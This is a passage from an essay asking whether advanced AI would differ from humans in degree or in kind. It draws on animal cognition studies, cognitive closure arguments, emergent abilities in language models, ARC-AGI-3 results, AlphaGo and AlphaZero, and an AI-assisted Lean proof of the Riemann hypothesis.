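That is correct, but it is equally true of people, AGI and specialised programs. The theorem also doesn't imply that a specialist will beat a generalist at a real task, because it averages over every possible problem, and most of those have no pattern. Goldfeder and colleagues support that claim with a separate argument about resources. A system that uses all its capacity for one task should do better at it than a system of the same size that also has to do others. For example, they doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry would predict the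 shapes of proteins as well as the specialised program AlphaFold does.

How much a generalist loses depends on what its tasks have in common. Learning French takes time away from learning Spanish but also makes Spanish easier. The authors accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, and that one system could match the specialists by containing specialised parts. A general system could also run a specialist program such as AlphaFold. The argument is therefore more a reason to expect AGI to contain or use specialists, as companies do, than to expect it to be narrow.

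The paper proposes replacing the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything they do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. It is measured by how quickly it learns. The authors expect AI to be strong and people weak in areas such as statistics with very many variables and models of complicated mechanisms. People can do a little of both, so these are better examples of a difference in degree, or at most of a difference in kind in practice, than of tasks wholly outside the human range.

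### Counting the possible functions

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that Turing-completeness misses the point. Even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they call "far from an obvious fact", people have limited memory, time and attention. We can therefore represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the vast number of possible functions, or rules that turn inputs into outputs.

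A function that takes 50 inputs, each of them 0 or 1, and answers yes or no has 2^50 possible combinations of inputs, or about 1.1 × 10^15. Fifty such inputs are about as much as a black-and-white picture of seven pixels by seven. An arbitrary function can give either answer to each combination, so the only way to write it down is to list all the answers, which takes one bit each. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain, the connections between its neurons, range from about 10^14 to 10^15. If each stores a few bits at most, a single arbitrary function would take up most or all of a brain's storage.

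LeCun has made the same point about eyesight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if each is either on or off, the list of answers for one yes-or-no function would be 2^1,000,000 bits long. That number has more than 300,000 digits.

But larger machines hardly do better. Each additional input doubles the length of the list, so a computer with a million times the brain's storage could handle only about 20 more inputs. A computer that stored one bit on every atom in the observable universe (perhaps 10^80 atoms) could handle about 265, too few to store an arbitrary function of a 17-by-17-pixel picture. The count therefore shows that people are not universal in practice and that no AGI could be either, but it is not by itself a reason to think that they differ in kind.

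A machine with more storage than a brain can represent many more functions, but that matters only if some of the extra ones are useful. Almost all of the functions in the count are lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would ever want to compute. Functions with a pattern can need very little storage. For example, a machine can find out whether an odd number of the 50 inputs are 1 by going through them and flipping a switch at every 1. The full list of answers would be 10^15 bits long, but this method needs only one bit of memory, plus enough to keep track of the position in the inputs.

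Useful functions may usually be of this sort. A speaker at a panel on intelligence hosted by CBMM, a research centre at MIT, called the underlying difficulty the "curse of dimensionality". A system that computes a function of more than a few inputs may need a number of parameters, or adjustable settings, that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, intelligent behaviour can avoid this difficulty and be efficient to compute if it consists of many simple functions of a few variables each. Suppose a function of 50 inputs combines them two at a time until one answer is left. This takes 49 small functions, each of which needs a list of only four answers. If the order of the combinations is fixed, 196 bits are enough to specify the whole function, instead of 10^15.

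This also limits what the count can show about Deutsch's argument, which is about explanations. A random list of answers has no explanation beyond the list itself. The count is a better objection to Hassabis's claim that a general system can learn anything computable, although he qualified that claim with "given enough time and memory".

The harder case for Deutsch is between the short rule and the random list. Something might have an explanation with real structure that is still too long for a person to take in. If the shortest version filled a million books, a person reading one a day would need more than 2,700 years to finish it. An AGI with enough speed and memory could understand the whole explanation, and nothing about that would be supernatural. Forty people could divide the books among themselves and finish in about 70 years, but each would have read only a fortieth of the explanation.

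## The argument that some minds could do what humans cannot

An explanation that fills a million books is too long for one person to take in. In his case for quality superintelligence, Bostrom argues that the design of human brains may also prevent us from doing some things that a mind of the same size and speed but a different design could do.

### What animals and people lack

Other animals have no complex language, make few tools and can hardly plan ahead. Bostrom argues that a shortage of computing power or teamwork doesn't fully explain this. A sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of ours, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. He concludes that much of the difference comes from particular features of the human brain. He also takes amusia, an impaired ability to perceive music, as evidence that particular talents need particular circuits. There may be valuable circuits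 that no human has.

But brain size is a crude measure of computing power. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but fewer than six billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, which does most of the reasoning. People have about 16 billion there, so the elephant may have less of the computing power that matters for reasoning. However, by one estimate, the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex. Bostrom is probably right that the amount of computing power isn't the whole explanation, but it may explain more than he allows.

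A mind that lacks an ability may still get the same result another way. Bats find their way by echoes, and people can build sonar to do the same. Someone who can't recognise faces may still know a friend by voice or walk. An ability would make a difference in kind in practice only if people could not replace it with tools, slow work or some other talent.

Bostrom expects such abilities to matter for problems whose parts all depend on each other, so that nobody can solve or check one part separately. He compares them to writing *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust did alone and a large group of bad novelists probably could not do. He admits that he can't list these problems. He suggests that perhaps nobody has tried very hard, or that we may be unable even to conceive of some of them. The second explanation is possible, but people would also fail to list such problems if there were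 none.

### Darwin and his critics

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the minds of humans and the higher animals differ in degree and not in kind. In a passage that Penn (2011) quotes in *why are we so odd*, he still called the difference "enormous" and thought it would remain "immense" even if an ape had improved as much as dogs have since they were wolves.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. They think many animals can learn relations they perceive, such as which of two monkeys dominates the other, but only humans can reason about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike.

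Some animals appear to pass tests of this ability. In one, the animal sees two identical pictures, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different pictures, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Baboons and pigeons have learned versions of this task with larger sets of pictures. Penn and colleagues think they do so by judging how much variety each set contains, without any idea of sameness. One measure of variety is entropy,

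H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the share of the set that each picture makes up. Sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4 bits and two different pictures have only 1 bit, while any number of identical pictures has none. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find "different" much harder to recognise with two pictures than with sixteen.

Joël Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in 2001. They trained two baboons and two people on sets of sixteen pictures and then reduced the number. With only two pictures, the baboons did as well as before when the pictures were the same, but no better than chance when they were different. The change hardly affected the people. Two baboons are a small sample, but the result suggests that the two species solved the same task by different methods, which would be a structural difference.

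*Darwin's mistake* disagrees with Darwin less than its title suggests. Penn and colleagues call their disagreement "hedged", and say in a note that all biological differences are ultimately matters of degree. They use "discontinuity" to mean a large gap between the abilities of living species. They say humans come much closer than other animals to a physical symbol system, a machine that builds thoughts out of separate symbols according to rules. In such a machine, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same parts in different roles. Darwin could have accepted such a gap, as long as it evolved gradually.

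Penn and colleagues' explanation of the gap would support Bostrom's argument. Holyoak and John Hummel had built LISA, a computer model that finds analogies by adding a second system to a simpler kind of memory. Getting a neural network to do this proved hard, and Penn and colleagues infer that the ability is unlikely to be a mere by-product of a bigger brain. They think one such addition was necessary, though not sufficient, for language, logic, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds. If so, a fairly specific change made many new abilities possible, but LISA shows only that a brain could work this way.

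Other psychologists objected. Thomas Suddendorf, in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), attributed the apparent gap to the extinction of our closest relatives and called it premature to explain everything by one trait. Wasserman, in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), suggested that animals might reason better about relations if they had the right experiences first. Nobody yet knew which early experiences lead to this ability in children. If Wasserman is right, some of the gap comes from upbringing rather than the brain's design.

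### Testing apes and young children

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to find out where the human advantage begins. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but could not read and had not started school. Some tasks were physical and dealt with space, quantities and causes. The others were social and dealt with learning from others, communicating and understanding what people intend. Testing took three to five hours per participant.

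The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about as much on both. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses, overall and on some of the tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
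| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Telling which tools will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The tie depends heavily on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. Without it, the children would lead on physical tasks by about 73% to 67%. They did better than the chimpanzees on the other three tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore concede that humans may have a more general talent for understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. Without the copying task, the children's social lead shrinks from 38 points to about 20. That is still a large lead, but the division between physical and social ability is less clear than it appears from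 the averages.

The researchers also consider whether the apes did badly because humans designed and ran the tests. Discomfort is an unlikely explanation, because the children were shyer than the apes with new people and objects, and shyness didn't predict social scores in either the children or the apes.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that young children's main advantage is in learning from the people around them, and that they acquire most other distinctively human skills this way. They expect a child raised outside any culture to develop few of those skills. On this account, a change in one area of the brain eventually gave people abilities in every field, including quantum theory. But most of those abilities came from what people learned, and a person with the same change but no one to learn from would not have had them.

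### Newer evidence on how apes reason

Recent experiments have found apes doing things that many researchers thought only humans could do. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), tested whether chimpanzees weigh evidence. They hid food in one of two places, gave the chimpanzee evidence for one place, and let it choose. Then they gave it evidence for the other place and let it choose again. ScienceAlert reports that seeing the food counted as strong evidence, and hearing a rattle or seeing crumbs as weak. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their minds when the first evidence was weak and the second strong than when the order was reversed.

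The talk *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes two further experiments, with 22 chimpanzees each. In one, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed that it was a picture of an apple on a screen. The chimpanzees switched locations more often than when the screen turned out to be clear, although they had learned nothing new about the other location. In the other experiment, a competitor chose the opposite location. The chimpanzees gave way more often when the competitor had evidence and they had none than when the reverse was true. The second result is weaker, because chance alone would produce one as strong in about one experiment in 23.

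The picture experiment is a possible counterexample to Penn and colleagues, because the chimpanzees seem to reason about the connection between their evidence and the food. A simpler explanation is that a location with only a picture of an apple has become less attractive to them. Responding to that would still be sensible, but it wouldn't require any thought about evidence.

Field studies have also narrowed the gap. Wild chimpanzees in Senegal sometimes let others take their tools, mostly between mothers and offspring. *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours* (Hernandez-Aguilar, 2026) reports that the giver then uses tools less and the recipient uses them more, which meets a common definition of teaching. The Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees learn when to use some of their calls* reports that chimpanzees learn the meaning of one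 call, a "raspberry" sound, rather than inherit it.

There are also negative results. English speakers can tell from the preceding word whether "duck" is a bird or an action ("the duck", "to duck"). *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity* tested two macaques and Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned a large vocabulary of symbols, for a similar use of order and found no evidence of it. Studies of this kind often share the same few animals. The *EVApeCognition* dataset covers 150 publications from one German research centre, which together tested only 81 apes.

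If these findings hold up, fewer human abilities are wholly absent in apes. That favours Darwin's view, but it weakens Bostrom's argument less than one might expect. If chimpanzees already weigh evidence and teach their young, the change that separated us from them was smaller than it seemed. Yet only our species has built telescopes, so this looks like a threshold difference.

### Hunter-gatherers and culture

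The threshold may have been cultural. People today draw on about 300,000 years of our species' discoveries, so a comparison between a physicist and a chimpanzee includes the effects of all those discoveries. Bostrom answers that many human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, so they can't depend entirely on membership of a large society.

Grace, who ran the reading group behind *Superintelligence 5*, doubts that this evidence shows much. An isolated band still has a language and tools passed down from earlier generations. She points out that if humans were unusual only in how well they accumulate knowledge, one would expect such bands to have much the same abilities. Bostrom partly concedes this in a note, observing that a group's ancestors also form a kind of collective intelligence.

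The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland illustrate how much a small group depends on inherited knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They went without both for around forty years, although both would have been very useful, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them. The survivors had ordinary human brains and had probably seen kayaks, but that was not enough for them to reinvent kayaks.

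Culture can't be the whole explanation either, because apes who grow up among people don't become like people. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee called Gua and raised her with their baby son Donald for nine months. Gua was ahead of him on some early tests but never learned to speak, and Donald began to imitate her barks. Later attempts to teach apes sign language or symbols achieved much more, but no ape has learned to hold an ordinary conversation.

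Human brains do differ from those of apes, and the difference may lie largely in how well people learn from each other. The first humans with modern brains didn't build telescopes, and their descendants took most of the 300,000 years since to invent writing. After another change of the same size, a mind with a new talent might likewise need a long time, or many collaborators, before it could do anything spectacular. An AI could go through this process much faster, but comparing ourselves with apes exaggerates what the talent would achieve at first.

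### Whether there is another step above us

The comparison with apes could also fail because humans have already taken the last important step. Electronic circuits show how that can happen. In a circuit with only AND and OR gates, turning on another input can never turn off the output. Adding NOT gates removes this limit, and with enough gates of these three types, a circuit can compute any rule that turns on-off inputs into an on-off output. Adding a fourth type makes nothing new possible. For example, an "exclusive or" gate, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, can be replaced by four of the simpler gates.

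If reasoning about relations is similar, the first species that could do it without limit would have nothing further to gain in principle. Someone who can compare two relations can treat the comparison as another relation and compare that too. But people only approximate this, and most lose track after a few levels, so another mind could still be far better in practice.

Bostrom thinks it would be surprising if humans were at the top of the range of possible minds. There is no reason to expect evolution to have stopped at the best possible mind, and our ancestors started a technological civilisation soon, by evolutionary standards, after they became able to. We are therefore likely to be among the least intelligent creatures capable of starting one. Deutsch holds that people can already understand anything that can be explained. If so, our being at the top would not be a coincidence, because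 the step that made civilisation possible would also be the last one. Both accounts fit the history of our species, but they differ on whether humans still lack an important ability, so it helps to look at possible examples.

### A sense for programs

One candidate is a "codic cortex", a part of the mind that would specialise in the behaviour of computer programs. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* attributes the idea to Yudkowsky. People who see a cup halfway over the edge of a table can tell, without calculating anything, that it will fall. A mind with a codic cortex might notice a bug in a program just as easily.

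People can already get the same result slowly, because mathematicians know how to prove that a program does what it should, but such proofs take a lot of work. In 2009 an Australian team finished one for seL4, the core of an operating system, after about 20 person-years of work on about 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a system with 50 million lines would take about 115,000 person-years, so for large programs the difference could be one of kind in practice.

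Tools have reduced the human disadvantage in programming. The commenter regards many features of programming languages, such as automatic memory management, as crutches for people who are bad at programming. Such aids can be enough, though, and AI agents that write long computer-checked proofs are much better ones. Even a codic cortex could not be perfect, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that such a program would run for ever.

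### Holding more in mind

Another candidate is a much larger working memory, the set of ideas that someone can think about at once. Bostrom puts the human limit at four or five items. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can understand together. Fertiliser, for example, may help a crop only in wet years, and that may be true only on sandy soil. Most people coped with three variables, were slower and less accurate with four, and did no better than chance with five.

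Grace objects that if working memory is like a sheet of paper to write on, people already have paper. Another participant in the discussion replies that a computer can read or overwrite a library's worth of text in seconds, which nobody can do with paper. The objection is stronger if people may use computers too. There are more than eight trillion ways to choose five variables from a thousand. Checking them all would take a person about 260,000 years at one a second, but a computer checking a billion a second would finish in under two and a half hours.

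The computer has to be told what to look for, whereas a mind that held everything at once might notice a pattern that nobody had thought of searching for. How much it could notice depends on how it works. A commenter suggested that if a mind compares ideas in every possible order, the effort grows with the factorial of their number. Five ideas have 120 orders and nine have 362,880, about 3,000 times as many. Twenty have more than two billion billion, so no machine could work this way with thousands of ideas.

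People also get round the limit on working memory by treating many things as one. An engineer can think of an engine as a single item with a certain thrust and weight, and ignore its thousands of parts. This works when the parts affect the rest of the aircraft only through a few quantities. A larger working memory would be hardest to replace when the parts affect the rest of the system through many quantities and there is no time to work slowly. Some problems in biology may be like this, but a problem often looks impossible to divide until somebody finds the right way to do it.

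### Better intuitions

People understand some subjects by borrowing intuitions from other subjects. Grace notices that she thinks about macroeconomics as if it involved water, and about mathematics as if it involved physical objects. She takes this as a sign that machines could do much better. A mind might have specialised abilities for understanding markets or probabilities, as humans have for recognising faces.

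Mathematics offers some evidence that notation and patience can make up for a lack of intuition, at least for some results. People cannot picture a four-dimensional cube, but they can work out that it has 16 corners, since each of a corner's four coordinates can be 0 or 1. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions is densest, though no one can visualise it. A mind that could see in eight dimensions might have found the answer at a glance, and it might also have thought of questions that have never occurred to us.

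Each of these candidates has a partial substitute. The substitutes work best once somebody has a concept and can write it down, so the hardest limit to overcome would be an inability to form the concept at all.

### Cognitive closure

The linguist Noam Chomsky illustrates this limit with a rat in a maze. He says the rat can learn to turn right at every second junction but not at every prime-numbered one, however long it practises, because it can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky thinks people must have limits of the same sort. He calls questions beyond those limits "mysteries" and questions within them "problems".

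Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that if the structure of a mind limits which concepts it can form, there will be thoughts that it cannot have. He called such a mind epistemically bounded and saw no good reason to think that ours is an exception. The argument applies equally to an AGI, which would have a structure of its own. Its limits might differ from ours, so each could have thoughts that the other couldn't.

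In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that humans cannot understand what property of the brain makes it conscious. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts can lead it to understand that property. We can observe our experiences through introspection, but not the neurons involved, and when we examine a brain we observe only its physical parts. McGinn argues that we form new scientific concepts by extending what we perceive, as when we think of atoms as very small objects, so studying the brain this way only gives us more physical facts. He doesn't consider the missing property supernatural, and a differently designed mind might find it simple to understand. If he is right, such a mind would, in principle, differ from ours in kind.

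The weakest step in McGinn's argument is the claim about how scientists form concepts. Quantum states are not like anything people perceive, and physicists found them partly by following the mathematics. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that people may be able to represent things they can't grasp intuitively, because they can extend their minds with mathematics, models and instruments. McGinn would have to show that no extension of this kind could ever explain consciousness, and a survey of the concepts we have now can't show that.

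Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. He argued that a monkey can't even understand questions about electrons, so it doesn't count as failing to answer them. We do understand the question about consciousness, and our language lets us understand endless new sentences, including those that might answer it.

But understanding a question is much easier than understanding its answer. Andrew Wiles understood Fermat's Last Theorem when he was ten, but took another three decades to prove it. Thomas Nagel's thought experiment about a society where nobody ever develops beyond the mental age of nine also counts against Dennett. These people would have a complete language and could ask what light is, but they would presumably never understand Maxwell's equations. One of their philosophers might wrongly argue that they could understand everything because they could understand any sentence.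 Dennett's supporters can reply that Nagel assumes the limit, and that such people might get past it with enough time and good enough notation. Nobody has seen a society like this, so the example shows that language may not be enough, but not that we are in the same position.

It is hard to see how anyone could prove that humans can never answer a particular question, because an unsolved problem may only be difficult. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never know what stars are made of, and within thirty years chemists were identifying elements in stars from their light. If an AI produced a theory of consciousness that no person could follow, McGinn could take it as confirmation of his view, but others could reasonably ask how anyone knew that the theory was true.

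## What AI results show about jumps and about human understanding

A small improvement can make an impossible task possible. This is easier to study in AI than in animals because researchers can train the same kind of model at many sizes and test each one.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did little better than chance and large ones did far better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, on a test of three-digit sums and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below about 13 billion parameters, and scores rose quickly from there.

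Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability of about p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the improvement looked smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

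The criticism of all-or-nothing scoring is right, but such scores can still measure something important. Someone who needs the right total can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct. If accuracy rises smoothly but the answers suddenly become usable, that is a threshold difference.

Later work found some jumps that partial credit does not remove. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that, even under smooth scoring, models stayed at chance on certain tasks until their error in predicting ordinary text fell below a particular level. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small networks that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, most copies either learned a general method or failed to, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks got larger, so the odds of a jump changed smoothly even though individual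 copies differed sharply.

By 2025 the dispute was more about what a jump in scores means than about whether jumps happen. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued that year that a sudden rise in a score is not enough to show emergence, and that researchers also need to find a new and simpler organisation inside the model.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had found something like this in 2023, in a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The network first memorised the sums it had seen and failed on all others. Much later, it suddenly began to get the others right. The researchers found that it had built a method that treats numbers as rotations around a circle, and that this method had been forming gradually well before the score jumped. The network differed structurally before and after the jump, because looking up a memorised answer is a different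 operation from rotating around a circle. But gradual changes led from one to the other, and people already knew the method.

### Fifty steps in a row

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If a job has 50 steps that must all be right, and mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing it correctly is p⁵⁰, where p is the accuracy per step.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Longest job with at least an even chance |
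|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 13 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 60% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 692 steps |

A worker whose accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 99% seems only slightly better at any one step, but finishes a 50-step job almost 120 times as often. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the longest manageable job about ten times as long, so models can keep getting much more useful even when their scores on short questions have almost stopped rising.

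In practice, one mistake can make others more likely. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models a complete plan and all the facts they needed, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the job went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reasoned at length before each answer mostly avoided this problem.

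Workers can also correct mistakes. A worker who gets 90% of steps right at first, then finds and fixes nine out of ten errors, ends up with 99% right. A company can achieve the same by hiring inspectors. Someone who thinks AI differs from organisations only in degree can therefore accept the jump from 0.5% to 60% and point out that people have long known how to produce it.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. Using fewer actions earns a higher score. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

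The 50-step calculation shows how this could happen without a new ability. Suppose each game consisted of 50 decisions and one mistake ruined it. A model's score would rise from 1% to 70.3% if its accuracy on each decision improved from about 91% to just over 99%. Real games are more forgiving and their scoring is more complicated, but a system that gets most decisions right can still score near zero.

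Alternatively, the newer models may be able to do something the older ones couldn't do at all, such as work out an unstated goal. Overall scores from two dates aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Separate scores for exploring, identifying the goal and planning would help, especially if they included several models released between those dates.

The difference between the two setups is easier to interpret. Changing the setup around the same model raised its score by 30 points, much as a checklist or a better filing system may help a worker do better. So on this test, part of what looks like a limit of the model came from how people had set it up.

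Whatever the explanation, the result shows at most a threshold between earlier and later AI. It doesn't show that AI can do something people can't, because people could solve all the games from the start.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

About a month before ARC-AGI-3 came out, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. According to Johnson's account for the university, they think critics confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. They argue that we shouldn't require a machine to know everything or do every mental task, because no person can.

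Four scholars propose judging AI as we judge people, by increasingly demanding evidence. At the first level, a system can hold an adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The second level requires expert work in several fields, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. The scholars conclude that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that this is enough to count as general intelligence.

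One can object that the same evidence means less for a machine. A teenager who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly learn a new video game, because abilities tend to go together in people. They need not go together in AI. On ARC-AGI-3, soon afterwards, models with olympiad-level mathematics scored under 1% on games that people could work out for themselves. The scholars could reply that general intelligence doesn't have to be universal, and that by November the gap had mostly closed.

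A similar objection is that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new memories. But Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence, though he could not have held most jobs.

The scholars have a reasonable case under the definition of AGI used here. Their case has little bearing on companies, because the scholars compare AI with one person at a time. They also accept that language models learn very differently from people, so a model with the same general ability as a person would still differ structurally.

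### Move 37

By late 2026, AI had also made some discoveries at the scholars' third level. The question of whether people can follow such discoveries had come up ten years earlier, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, far from where players would normally have put it. To a professional, the move seemed to give Lee too much territory along the side. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, said it was not a human move and called it beautiful. Lee said afterwards that the move had convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

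AlphaGo included a network trained to predict human moves, which estimated the chance of a person playing this move at about one in 10,000. At that rate, one player in a team of 10,000 would have chosen it on average. The team would probably still have rejected it, so AlphaGo's advantage was more in judging the move than in thinking of it.

Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also given odds of one in 10,000. By this measure, the human move was as surprising as the machine's, though later analysis showed that a correct reply would have defeated Lee's move.

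Professional Go players soon learned from Go programs. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after programs surpassed people. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these were better than earlier novel moves.

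Move 37 is therefore weak evidence for ideas that people can't grasp. It is better evidence of a difference in kind in practice, because the best Go programs are now far stronger than any professional in ordinary play. But programs can have blind spots. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program, using a trick that researchers had found by training a second program to search for the first one's weaknesses. A defender of the degree view could say that the programs are only further along a scale on which human players are still improving.

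### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Copying a move is easier than understanding the idea behind it. Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested whether people could learn such ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without seeing human games. They published the work in 2023 and a journal version in 2025.

They first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from a worse one it had considered. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept, and kept it only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

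Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions without help. Next, they saw AlphaZero's solutions to positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally they tried new positions without help. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 25% to 42%, from 33% to 58% and from 38% to 44%.

Each grandmaster solved only 12 to 16 positions per stage, so the smallest gain amounts to one more correct answer. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The grandmasters also saw examples without any explanation in words, so it is unclear whether they learned the same concepts the researchers found in the network.

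Even so, the study gives some support to Deutsch's view that people can learn what a machine understands. It can't show that they can learn everything it understands, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts that a weaker program failed to learn. If AlphaZero had concepts that no human could grasp, this step would probably have removed them. The grandmasters also missed at least 42% of the positions at the end.

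### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, unlike in chess, an AI can produce a result that is certainly correct before anyone understands it. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 18 billion.

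On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with no paper explaining it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later.

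In outline, the proof finds an upper and a lower bound for one quantity. The lower bound extends the fact that a whole number other than zero is at least 1 in size. Both bounds have the same main term, so it cancels and doesn't need to be calculated. The remaining terms limit how far the primes can deviate from their expected pattern. The proof tightens this limit with a long chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link strengthens the result, but the loss from controlling errors grows with the square of the number of links. For primes up to x, about √x links gives the best balance, which is just enough to prove the hypothesis.

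#### Old ideas or new ones

Much of the material in the proof is familiar. After a first look, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seems to use "the full power of modern developments" in two large areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. No single person is likely to have mastered all of that, but mathematicians as a community had written it down. To this extent, the proof resembles what a large and very well-coordinated team of specialists might produce.

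The argument also contains something new. It develops one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov used polynomials with repeated zeros, such as (x − 3)², which has one at 3. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that a repeated zero has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, and that the decisive idea was to imitate it with the chain of theta lifts. Alpöge credits that idea to Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities also expect mathematicians to spend time explaining the proof's "new ideas".

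Mathematicians also usually make discoveries by finding new uses for known tools, so this novelty doesn't by itself separate AI from people. The speed is more unusual. By Alpöge's timeline, the work took from 6 October to 16 November.

#### The human part

Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes combining two ideas in a simplified problem and guiding Claude to the right setting for the real one, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. OpenAI released 377 results that month, and Torres reports that most came from a single prompt. By contrast, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Riemann proof seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise.

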